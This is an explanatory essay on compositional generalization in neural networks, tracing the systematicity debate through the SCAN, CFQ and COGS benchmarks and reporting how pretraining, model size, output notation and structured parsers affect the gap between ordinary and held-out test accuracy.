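# Does scale close the compositional generalization gap? Evidence from SCAN, COGS and CFQ

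## The systematicity argument and the SCAN test, 1988 to 2019

Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of parts that a learner has already met in other settings. Suppose an English speaker learns a made-up verb, "to dax". She can carry out the instruction "dax twice" straight away, though she has never heard the two words together, because she understands "twice" from "sing twice" and "walk twice". Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether artificial neural networks can do the same. (A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. It learns from examples, through small changes to the weights.)

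To test this ability, an experimenter divides a set of inputs and their correct outputs into training items and test items, a division called a split. A random split assigns items by chance, so the test items resemble the training items. A compositional split reserves certain combinations for the test. For example, the network might train on "dax", "walk" and "walk twice", then be tested on "dax twice". Experimenters usually score by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every symbol is right. This rule heavily penalizes long outputs, since a network that got 99% of individual symbols right, with independent errors, would score about 62% on outputs of 48 symbols. The compositional gap is the accuracy on test items drawn like the training items minus the accuracy on the held-out combinations, so a network that scores 99% on the first and 20% on the second has a gap of 79 points.

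Networks have grown enormously since the argument began, which raises the question of whether scale alone closes the gap. "Scale" can mean the size of a model (usually counted in adjustable weights), the amount of text in its pretraining (the long first round of training, before a language model is given a particular task), or the number and variety of tasks it trains on. Each can grow without the others, and a result about one is weak evidence about the rest.

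### Thoughts with parts

The dispute took its modern form in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their argument starts from systematicity, the observation that anyone who understands one combination of parts also understands related combinations. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist who memorizes sentences from a phrase book can lack this ability, and may know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat". Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the native speaker's ability by the fact that sentences have constituents. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on either side, then a speaker who can handle one order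 has everything needed to handle the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument from sentences to thoughts. They argue that understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so a person who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The explanation should be the same for thoughts as for sentences, which means that mental representations have parts too. They are also prepared to bet that this holds for animals, so an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

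Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that representations in connectionist networks have no constituent parts. A unit may be labeled "P and Q" for the human reader, but no component of the unit stands for P. So nothing in the design rules out a network with a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". An engineer can supply both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory of the mind has to explain what mechanism enforces it. They accept that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, as a computer's circuits do, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols and the network would be merely the hardware.

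Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that the mind must contain explicit rules. A symbol-processing machine can have its whole program wired in, and only the structures it works on need to be explicit.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, soon objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could hardly be the main point of disagreement. Researchers then proposed several models to meet the challenge, but Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, observed that it had generally been unclear whether these models succeeded. Part of the difficulty is the word "implement". If every successful network counts as an implementation of a symbol system, no network can refute the systematicity argument, and the argument then has little value as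 a claim about networks.

### Rules over variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave the argument a form that bears directly on training and testing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People extend universal relationships to arbitrary new instances.
2. A mind that applies operations to variables would do this as a matter of course, since an operation such as "copy x" works for any x.
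3. To extend a relationship to arbitrary instances, a network would have to generalize outside its training space.
4. The popular networks of the time could not do so.
5. Those networks therefore cannot explain how people extend universals, and the known networks that can do it succeed by implementing operations over variables.

Some of the evidence about people is good. Given that W X H becomes H X W, they readily turn S O C into C O S, and they can reverse rows of squiggles that are not letters at all. *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001) adds an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to strings of one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then looked longer when new syllables came in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the familiar one. The infants had clearly generalized to syllables they had not heard, but it is less clear whether they used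 a rule, since a suitably designed statistical learner might behave the same way. Marcus also grants that people do not always generalize freely. In a study of pointing, subjects who received altered feedback at one or two spots adjusted their aim mostly near those spots.

The training space needs a definition. Marcus treats each input as a list of features with values. An item lies inside the training space if every one of its values occurred somewhere in training, even when the combination is new. It lies outside if any single value is new. The reason that networks get stuck inside is back-propagation, the standard method of learning, which changes the weight of the connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j* by this amount:

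learning rate × (target of *j* − output of *j*) × output of *j* × (1 − output of *j*) × activation of *a*

If *a* is inactive throughout training, the last factor is always zero and the weight stays at its random initial value. The formula also contains no term for any other output unit, so even if nine output units have learned to copy their inputs, this does not help the tenth.

Marcus trained a network with ten input units, ten hidden units (units between input and output) and ten output units to copy strings of ten binary digits. He trained it only on even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. When he tested it on a string that ended in 1, it wrote 0 as the last digit. Adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or the order of the examples. He concedes that the network's answer fits the training data, but it is not the answer people give.

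In his 1998 paper, Marcus also tested whether familiarity with the items was enough for a network to generalize. He first trained a network to copy strings for both odd and even numbers, so that every unit had been in use, and then trained it to reverse strings for even numbers only. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. He concluded that generalization depends on the training space of the particular function, and that experience with the same items in another task does not carry over. This amounts to a prediction about pretraining, made long before anyone pretrained a language model on the web. Marcus also conceded that networks of this kind do generalize by similarity of use. When "John" and "Bill" occur in the same sentences in training, the two words come to produce nearly the same activity in the hidden units, and a network will then often treat them alike.

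In his 2001 book, Marcus argues that neural networks can have rules. A layered network with suitable weights copies its input just as a logic chip does. He objects that when several units represent each variable, back-propagation finds those weights only if training illustrates the function on every input and output unit. He also no longer treats symbol manipulation as a single hypothesis, but as separate hypotheses about operations over variables, recursively structured representations, and a distinction between individuals and kinds, each of which could be true or false independently. The 1998 paper offers a usable criterion for implementation, under which a network implements a symbolic procedure if it makes the same predictions and its intermediate states map onto those of the procedure. Test scores can only check whether the predictions match.

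By 2018 the networks were far larger, but Marcus was still unpersuaded. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists his criticisms of deep learning, the newer name for training networks with many layers. They include that it has a limited capacity for transfer and no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure.

### The design of SCAN

Meanwhile, networks had become good at machine translation, where most test sentences are new. This success could reflect compositional generalization, but with natural text it is hard to know which combinations were in the training data. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, therefore built an artificial language in which they controlled every combination. They called it SCAN, short for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks."

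A SCAN item pairs a command in simplified English with the one correct sequence of actions. The vocabulary has 13 words: four action verbs ("jump", "walk", "run", "look"), "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and", and "after". The six actions are JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN and RTURN. A small grammar generates all 20,910 permitted commands. The set is finite because the grammar has no recursion, so SCAN has little bearing on Marcus's arguments about recursive structure.

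The meaning of a command follows from its words step by step. Take "jump around left twice":

- "jump" gives JUMP.
- "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP.
- "jump around left" makes the agent jump at each step of a full turn: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
- "jump around left twice" repeats those eight actions, for 16 in total: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

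Anyone who has worked out what "around left" and "twice" do to "walk" can do this for "jump" as well.

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent seq2seq models. In these models, one network, the encoder, reads the command word by word and updates an internal state. A second network, the decoder, starts from the encoder's final state and produces the actions one at a time. They tried three kinds of recurrent network: the simple type that Marcus had criticized, and the newer LSTM and GRU, which have gates that control what the state retains. They ran each kind with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use individual input words. They also varied the number of layers, the number of units and the amount of dropout, the random silencing of units during training. They trained each of the resulting 180 architectures five times on every experiment, from different random starting weights.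 The best performer overall was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention.

These experiments used networks with at most 400 units per layer and no pretraining, each trained on one small task, so they don't test scale in the current sense.

### What the recurrent networks got right and wrong

| Split | Kept for the test | Best architecture on that split | Overall-best architecture | Gap for the overall best, against the random split |
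|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% of commands | 99.8% | 99.7% | none, by design |
| Length | commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% | 85.9 points |
| "Turn left" | all composed commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% | 9.7 points |
| Add-jump | all composed commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% | 99.6 points |

The overall-best network exceeded 99.5% accuracy on its training commands in each of these experiments, so the low scores do not come from a failure to learn the training set.

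The random split was easy for the gated networks, even with little training data. The overall-best network reached about 54% accuracy on the remaining commands when trained on 2% of them, and about 93% when trained on 4%. In the 2% condition, however, every test command without "and" or "after", whether alone or as half of a longer command, had also occurred in training, eight times on average, so the network only had to join familiar halves. Among the simple recurrent networks of the 1990s, the best one without attention scored under 1.5%, and it did no better on the training commands.

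In the length split, the training set contained all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the remaining 3,920. The overall-best network succeeded almost only on the shortest action sequences in the test set, and only when the command had eight or nine words. In training, every output of 20 or more actions came from a command of that length. The network failed on short commands with long outputs, such as "jump around left thrice" (four words, 24 actions), which did not appear in training.

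Lake and Baroni tested whether the networks failed the length split because the decoder stopped too soon, by forcing every output to the correct length. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.6% for the overall-best network, and from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best architecture on this split, a GRU with attention and 50 units. Even with the correct length, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 22.8% on sequences of 48. Longer sequences are harder to match exactly, but if errors were independent and equally likely at each action, accuracy would have fallen only to about 92%. Still, Lake and Baroni doubt that people could manage very long sequences either, so the length split is weaker evidence of a difference between people and networks than the add-jump split.

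Add-jump tests the "dax" example experimentally. The training set contained "jump" only as a bare command, but it contained every kind of command for the other verbs, including "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The experimenters made bare "jump" about a tenth of all training presentations to make sure that the networks mastered it. In a typical run, the overall-best network got two composed commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", both of which begin with a plain JUMP.

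Lake and Baroni point to the output side to explain why the model did so well on "turn left" under the same treatment. LTURN is part of the answer to many training commands, such as "walk left and jump left", so the decoder was often trained to produce it within longer sequences. JUMP occurred in the add-jump training set only as the whole answer to the bare command. The input side also differs, because "turn" and "left" each occur in other composed commands ("turn right twice", "walk left"), whereas "jump" occurs in none. In Marcus's terms, "jump" was a familiar item that lay outside the training space of "twice", "around" and the rest.

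The encoder's internal states show that the network did not relate "jump" to similar verbs. Lake and Baroni compared the final state for each command with the states for all training commands, using the cosine, which is 1 for states pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Similarly, "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), while the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. When the same architecture was trained on the random split, "jump" had sensible neighbours. Marcus had conceded in 1998 that networks could generalize by similarity, and these results show a limit of that ability. The network came to represent "run", "look" and "walk" similarly because they occurred in the same contexts. "Jump" did not occur in those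 contexts, so what the network had learned about "run" did not transfer to it.

Is the test fair? Lake and Baroni themselves suspected that a bare "jump" might give a network too little reason to class jumping with walking. So they added some composed "jump" commands to the training set and tested on the others, using the architecture that had done best on add-jump. With 8 such commands accuracy was 38.3%, with 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. ILake and Baroni read this curve as a sign of powerful generalization that is nonetheless not rule-based. A system with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x" needs only to find out that "jump" is a possible x, and eight examples should be ample. The networks improved by degrees instead. To my mind

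The curve is better evidence for their view than the 0.08% result, because it holds up against the objection that a lone "jump" is too obscure.

The errors on the "turn left" split support the same conclusion. In a typical run, the overall-best network made 45 mistakes, all on commands that used "and" or "after" to join "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", and it is hard to imagine a person who understands only the longer command.

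A sceptic could object that any statistical learner does badly when the test items come from a different distribution than the training items. Lake and Baroni accept this, but reply that whether the distributions differ depends on the level of description. For a learner that had extracted the rules, "jump twice" would be similar to the training items, and the training sets held enough evidence to extract those rules. They suspect that people would find add-jump easy, which is plausible, but they did not test anyone.

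Lake and Baroni also found the same problem outside SCAN. They trained a network to translate short English sentences into French, adding 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") to about 10,000 ordinary sentence pairs. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy" ("he is daxy"). It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training. Lake and Baroni suggested addressing such failures by building more structure into networks, or by training them on many small environments with similar rules so that the networks learn how to learn.

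In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) tested add-jump on a convolutional network, which processes a window of neighbouring words together instead of one word after another. It scored 69.2% on average, against 1.2% for the best LSTM and 12.5% for a GRU tested by other researchers. On another split, which kept "around" and "right" apart in training, it reached 56.7%, against 2.5% for an LSTM. On the length split it scored near zero, because its encoding of word positions did not extend past the lengths in training. Its add-jump errors were spread about evenly across words, whereas they should have clustered on particular words, such as "thrice", if the network had learned some rules and missed others. For example, it executed "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". A network can therefore get most add-jump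 commands right without a consistent rule, so a high score on this split does not by itself prove that it has learned one. The convolutional network also had about four times as many weights as the best LSTM, and Dessì and Baroni left a tighter comparison to future work.

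## COGS and CFQ, two broader tests, 2019 to 2023

SCAN is so small that 38 rules can generate it. By 2020 researchers had built networks that did much better on several of its splits, but Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, found it unclear whether this progress would carry over to natural language. SCAN cannot test, for example, whether a learner who has met a verb only in the active ("The crocodile blessed William") also understands it in the passive ("A muffin was blessed"). Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, objected that most earlier splits hold out combinations by a single feature, such as output length, and they considered the choice of feature rather arbitrary.

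### CFQ and compound divergence

Keysers and his co-workers at Google built Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. Each question comes with a query in SPARQL, a database language, that finds the answer in Freebase, a large public collection of facts. The experimenters replace names with placeholders, so that the network does not also have to learn to recognize names. One pair looks like this:

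- Question: `Did M0 executive produce M1`
- Query: `SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced M1 }`

Here M0 stands for Agustin Almodovar and M1 for the film *Deadfall*. The query counts the matching facts in the database, and the answer is no. Harder questions combine more verbs and relations. One might be whether a film editor employed by two named organizations also produced, directed and wrote a certain film.

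A set of 443 rules generates the questions and their queries. These rules are the dataset's atoms, and a compound is a combination of several of them. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

To measure how far a training set and a test set differ, Keysers and colleagues use this formula:

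D = 1 − Σ pᵃ q¹⁻ᵃ

The sum is over all atoms (or all compounds), where *p* and *q* are the relative frequencies of each in training and in the test. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The exponent *a* is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

A toy case with two compounds shows why the exponents differ. Let their frequencies be (0.9, 0.1) in training and (0.1, 0.9) in the test:

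- With *a* = 0.5, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3, so D = 0.40.
- With *a* = 0.1, the sum is about 0.125 + 0.722, so D ≈ 0.15.

If the second compound never appears in training, so that the training frequencies are (1, 0), D rises to 0.68 with *a* = 0.5 but to 0.87 with *a* = 0.1. The low exponent therefore keeps D small when a compound is merely rare in training and raises it sharply when the compound is absent. Keysers and colleagues wanted this for compounds because a learner that has seen a combination even occasionally does not have to work it out from its parts. For atoms, they wanted the training and test frequencies to match, so that unfamiliar parts could not explain a low score.

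A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split makes the divergence between the training and test sets as large as possible for compounds while keeping it at or below 0.02 for atoms. A program builds the split by adding questions one at a time to either set, and sometimes removing one. The three MCD splits of CFQ reach a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length. Random samples from the training and test sets of an MCD split look almost the same to a reader.

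Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer. The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses attention to relate all the words of a sentence to one another instead of reading them in order. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. The researchers also made MCD splits of SCAN.

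| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | CFQ gap | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 82.5 points | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 80.6 points | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 79.1 points | 1.2% |

A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because all three networks still scored above 95% on the random split when trained on a tenth of the data. The choice of MCD split matters a good deal. The networks reached 29% to 37% on the first, so the other two must have been far harder. The most common error there was leaving out part of the query, such as ignoring the word "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

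Across splits of varying difficulty, compound divergence predicted accuracy well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a measure accounts for) between 0.81 and 0.88. The ratio of training length to test length had an R² of only 0.11 to 0.22. This comparison somewhat favors compound divergence, because Keysers and colleagues built most of their splits to differ in it and did not control length. They also found that the split by output length was harder than its divergence would suggest, so length lowers accuracy somewhat on its own.

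Kim and Linzen objected that a CFQ split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. An MCD split tests a statistical mixture of combinations, so when a network fails, it is hard to say which abilities it lacks. In COGS, by contrast, a linguist chooses each gap, and the held-out combination never occurs in training.

### COGS and its 21 cases

COGS asks a network to translate an English sentence into a logical form, a notation that spells out who did what to whom. For example:

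- Sentence: `A dog found the ball.`
- Logical form: `*ball(x_4); dog(x_1) AND find.agent(x_2, x_1) AND find.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Each variable's number is its word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so `x_1` is the dog and `x_2` is the act of finding. The agent is the one who finds, the theme is what is found, and the asterisk marks "the".

The COGS training set has 24,155 items. Most are ordinary sentences from a grammar whose sentence types account for 70–80% of the sentences in five English corpora. The rest introduce particular words, either alone or in a single sentence. The generalization set contains 1,000 items for each of 21 cases.

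Eighteen of these cases are lexical, which means that a familiar word turns up in a familiar structure where it never stood before. "Hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test contains "The baby liked the hedgehog." The other three cases are structural, because the structure of the sentence is itself new:

- **Modifier on the subject.** In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). In the test they modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned").
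- **Nested clauses.** Training sentences go as deep as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", which has a nesting depth of 2. Test sentences have depths from 3 to 12.
- **Nested prepositional phrases.** The depths are the same, but the nesting is of the kind in "the ball in the bottle on the table".

On test items drawn from the same distribution as the training items, the Transformer scored 96% and the LSTMs 99%. On the generalization set, the Transformer scored 35%, an LSTM that reads the sentence in one direction 32%, and an LSTM that reads it in both directions 16%, leaving gaps of 61, 67 and 83 points. Kim and Linzen trained each network five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The generalization scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, while the ordinary test scores barely varied. Networks that learned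 the training distribution equally well therefore generalized differently because of the seed alone.

The averages conceal very different results. The Transformer scored 99% on verbs that it had met only in the active and now had to understand in the passive, but 0% when a name that it had met only in isolation ("Paula") became a subject. More exposure helped in such lexical cases. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of introductory examples per word from 1 to 100, the Transformer's overall score rose from 35% to 63%, much as a few extra "jump" commands had helped on SCAN. The structural cases stayed at or near zero for every network. (A Transformer with about five times as many weights did no better on the whole set.)

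People also struggle with sentences nested 12 levels deep, but they can follow three to five levels, and at those depths the best network scored 3%. In about 90% of the errors on nested sentences, the network ended its output too early.

### How much of the failure comes from the notation

A single COGS score is easy to misread. Of the 21 cases, 18 are lexical, so a network that gets all of those right scores 86% even if it fails every structural item. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) therefore ask researchers to report the structural cases separately.

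The original 35% also partly reflected how the model was trained. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, note that an earlier group had raised the Transformer from 35% to 81% by training it for longer and changing how it encodes word positions. Their own Transformer scored 81.3% with about 4 million weights, fewer than half as many as Kim and Linzen's. Scale did not contribute to this 46-point improvement, and none of it came from subject modifiers or deeper clauses, where the network stayed at or below 0.4%.

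Wu and colleagues then asked whether the structural failures were really failures to represent meaning. A logical form is only one way to write down a meaning, and they suspected that three incidental details of the COGS notation caused many of the failures.

COGS represents each variable with three symbols (an x, an underscore and a number). Removing the x and underscore doesn't change the meaning, but it raised the Transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that appeared only as subjects in training and as objects in the test. The Transformer had probably learned to predict an x after a comma, because in the training outputs an x follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, follows one 4,279 times.

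Deeper nesting always makes the output longer, so the test contains positions and variable numbers that never occurred in training, and for which the network has only random initial representations. Wu and colleagues made training items longer without nesting them more deeply by joining existing examples end to end. Before this change, the Transformer scored 8.4% on nested prepositional phrases and 0.4% on nested clauses. Afterwards, both it and the LSTM beat the best published results. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, later measured the same kind of Transformer at 40.2% and 52.4% respectively. Those scores come from a version of the dataset that combines this change with several others and has a more lenient scoring rule. Length therefore explains a large part of the failure on nesting,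 though a gap of about 50 points remains.

Finally, variables take their numbers from word positions. Modifiers in the training set always follow the verb, so they appear with fairly high numbers, and a network can learn this as a rule about modifiers. Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence and scattered the filler word "um" through other sentences. The Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%, and the LSTM's from 0% to 8.7%. When they instead added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in the version that labels these modifiers like the prepositional ones, accuracy rose to 82.7% for the Transformer and 88.7% for the LSTM. I would not credit that increase to the notation, because the new sentences contain modified subjects, the structure the test was meant to withhold.

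ReCOGS, the revised dataset, leaves those sentences out. It also numbers the variables randomly and accepts any consistent renaming of them. Sentences with modified subjects remain very hard. The LSTM gets 13.4% of them right and the Transformer 4.5%. The Transformer does better (19.7% in Bruns's runs) if the numbers still follow word order, so the old notation also helped networks somewhat.

The test may also be unfair, because a learner who has seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently. Kim and Linzen checked a corpus of speech to children and found 13 modified subjects and more than 100 modified objects. Children thus hear a little of the evidence that is missing from COGS's training set, and nobody had tested whether people would generalize without it.

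However, the notation cannot fully explain the failures. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, point out that the sentences with modified subjects are no longer than the training sentences. Yao and Koller also replaced the logical forms with part-of-speech labels such as "noun" and "verb", which contain no variables, and two pretrained seq2seq models still scored 0% on modified subjects. A simple program that gives each word its most frequent label scored 92%, though it was built to produce exactly one label per word, which the seq2seq models had to learn.

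### Parsers with built-in structure

Because the structural cases are so hard to learn, an obvious remedy is to build the structure into the parser. Weißenhorn and colleagues did this with the AM parser, in which a neural network gives each word a small piece of meaning and predicts a tree that shows how the pieces combine. Fixed rules then combine them. One rule fills an empty slot, as when "Emma" becomes the agent of "said", and another attaches a modifier. The researchers compared the AM parser with LeAR, an earlier parser that also builds a tree and computes a sentence's meaning from its parts.

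| System | Dataset | Modifier on the subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Kim and Linzen | COGS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, Wu and colleagues | COGS | 0% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| The same design, retrained by Bruns | ReCOGS with position-based numbers | 19.7% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| AM parser | COGS with 100 introductory examples per word | 78% | 100% | 99% |
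| LeAR | COGS | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Hand-written program, Bruns | ReCOGS with position-based numbers | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

The best version of the AM parser relies on word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model, and on information about the distance between words. Without the distances, it scored 41% on nested prepositional phrases because it had not learned the COGS convention that each phrase modifies the noun just before it. Without BERT or the extra introductory examples, it still averaged 74.6% on the structural cases, far above any ordinary seq2seq model in the comparison.

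Weißenhorn and colleagues conclude that compositional generalization requires compositional parsers, but the last row of the table is evidence against that requirement. Bruns hand-wrote a program in a language whose operations a Transformer can carry out. The program matches 19 flat sentence patterns without building a tree, and it uses a simple rule to skip any noun that follows a preposition when it looks for the agent or theme. A Transformer can therefore represent a good solution, but training does not produce it. Marcus made much the same point about copying in 2001. The trained networks behave as though they lacked the skipping rule. In simple sentences where a modified agent came before the verb and the network got only the agent wrong, it chose the noun nearest the verb about 97% of the time. This is like reading "the cake on the table burned" to mean that the table burned.

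Built-in rules also help only with the structures they cover. SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS, has 17 structural cases. The AM parser averages 70.8% on them, against about 40% for two pretrained language models, but it scores 0% on two cases. Its rules cannot express the answer for one of these, relative clauses about an indirect object. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) trained a network to learn the combining rules from data, with each word's state depending only on its neighbours at every step. The network scored 67.3% overall. It was perfect on nesting down to depth 12 but scored 0% on subjects with prepositional modifiers, because its training data had no modifiers to the left of a verb.

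*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) went back to fixed rules but made them distinguish left from right, which the AM parser's rules do not. Accuracy on subjects with prepositional modifiers rose to 92.8%, from 57.6% for the AM parser. The overall score was 75.9%, but its lead over the AM parser was smaller than the variation between training runs. A larger and newer pretrained encoder then raised the same system's score to 90.7%, with big gains on nested clauses, where the smaller encoder had often failed to give the rules the right word types.

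## Pretraining, larger models and prompting, 2020 to 2026

Wei's parser improved with a larger encoder, but it has fixed rules for combining meanings, which ordinary seq2seq models lack. Measuring the effect of scale on those models requires separating factors that usually change together: the number of weights, the pretraining, the output format, and how the model is given examples.

### Size and training settings

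The simplest test of scale changes only the number of weights, as Kim and Linzen did on COGS with three Transformers without pretraining. The smallest, with 5.3 million weights, scored 37% on the generalization set. The standard one, with 9.5 million, scored 35%, and the largest, with 45 million, scored 20%. All three got about 95% of ordinary test items right. The largest model's scores varied widely between random seeds (a standard deviation of 26 points), so its low average is weak evidence that size hurts generalization, but there is no sign that it helps. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) also found that larger models generalized worse on SCAN and COGS when trained from scratch.

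Meanwhile, small models got much better. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the COGS score from 35% to 81%, mostly by training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once a model no longer improves on items drawn like the training items. A COGS model gets nearly all of those right long before it has finished learning to generalize. Switching off early stopping in the original code, with no other changes, raised the score to 65%. The remaining gain came from rescaling the numbers that represent words and positions, and from two changes to the training procedure. The original setup was also so fragile that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 gave a score of 2.5%.

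The new settings helped less on the MCD splits of CFQ, where the average rose from 19% to 20%. On SCAN, Csordás and colleagues encoded the distances between words instead of each word's absolute position. Their model reached 100% on a version of the length split that allowed training outputs of up to 26 actions instead of 22, which added commands such as "jump around left thrice" to the training set. With the original limit of 22, the same model scored 20%. About 80% of the test commands in the original split involve combinations that never occur in training, so the new encoding mostly helped the model end its output at the right point.

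### What pretraining adds

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion weights. T5 is a seq2seq Transformer that Google had pretrained on web text. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they also trained the smallest version from random weights. Pretraining helped significantly on CFQ and on every SCAN split that holds out a word, a phrase or a template, and it nearly solved add-jump. However, it lowered accuracy on the length split by 8.5% on average, and it helped on CFQ only for lengths that occurred in training.

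Furrer and colleagues suspect that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for one another. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding that their LSTM's representation of "jump" was isolated from those of similar verbs. T5's pretraining text uses "jump", "run" and "walk" in similar sentences, so what the model learns about "run twice" can carry over to "jump twice". The result counts against Marcus's prediction that experience with the same items in another task would not help.

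Word similarity probably doesn't fully explain why pretraining helps. Orhan found that pretraining only on natural languages other than English, or only on programming languages, improved generalization on SCAN and COGS, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made it worse. He also found that the benefits of pretraining were clearer in larger models, so the effect of size depends on whether a model is pretrained.

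The best CFQ result in Furrer and colleagues' experiments was 42.1% on the MCD splits, against a previous best of 18.9%. It came from the 11-billion-weight T5 together with a change of output format, so it doesn't measure the effect of size alone. The query for "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" normally needs four clauses, one for each pairing of a director and a film. Furrer and colleagues trained the model to write the much shorter `{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}`, which a program then expanded into the full query.

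On COGS, pretraining improved overall accuracy surprisingly little. T5-base, the second-smallest T5 model, scores 83% with Orhan's training code, two percentage points more than the small Transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch. T5-base gets 96% of the lexical items right, which implies that it gets only about 5% of the structural ones right.

### Scaling to 540 billion weights

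Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) ran the fullest scaling study of its time, *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They adapted T5 and PaLM, a larger Google language model, in three ways. Fine-tuning updates all the weights. Prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and learns 100 artificial "words" to put in front of every input. In-context learning also keeps the weights fixed, and puts solved examples in the prompt.

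| Method | Model | COGS, held-out | COGS gap | CFQ, mean of MCD splits | CFQ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | T5-small (60 million weights) | 88.7% | 11.3 points | 27.8% | 71.6 points |
| Fine-tuning | T5-11B | 89.8% | 10.2 points | 36.7% | 62.9 points |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM-8B | 90.6% | 9.4 points | 34.0% | 65.6 points |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM-62B | 93.6% | 6.4 points | 53.4% | 45.8 points |
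| Prompt tuning | T5-11B | 89.5% | 10.5 points | 38.1% | 59.8 points |
| In-context learning | PaLM-8B | 32.1% | 12.7 points | 1.0% | 14.3 points |
| In-context learning | PaLM-62B | 44.8% | 18.4 points | 4.3% | 28.9 points |
| In-context learning | PaLM-540B | 58.8% | 18.3 points | 8.4% | 46.6 points |

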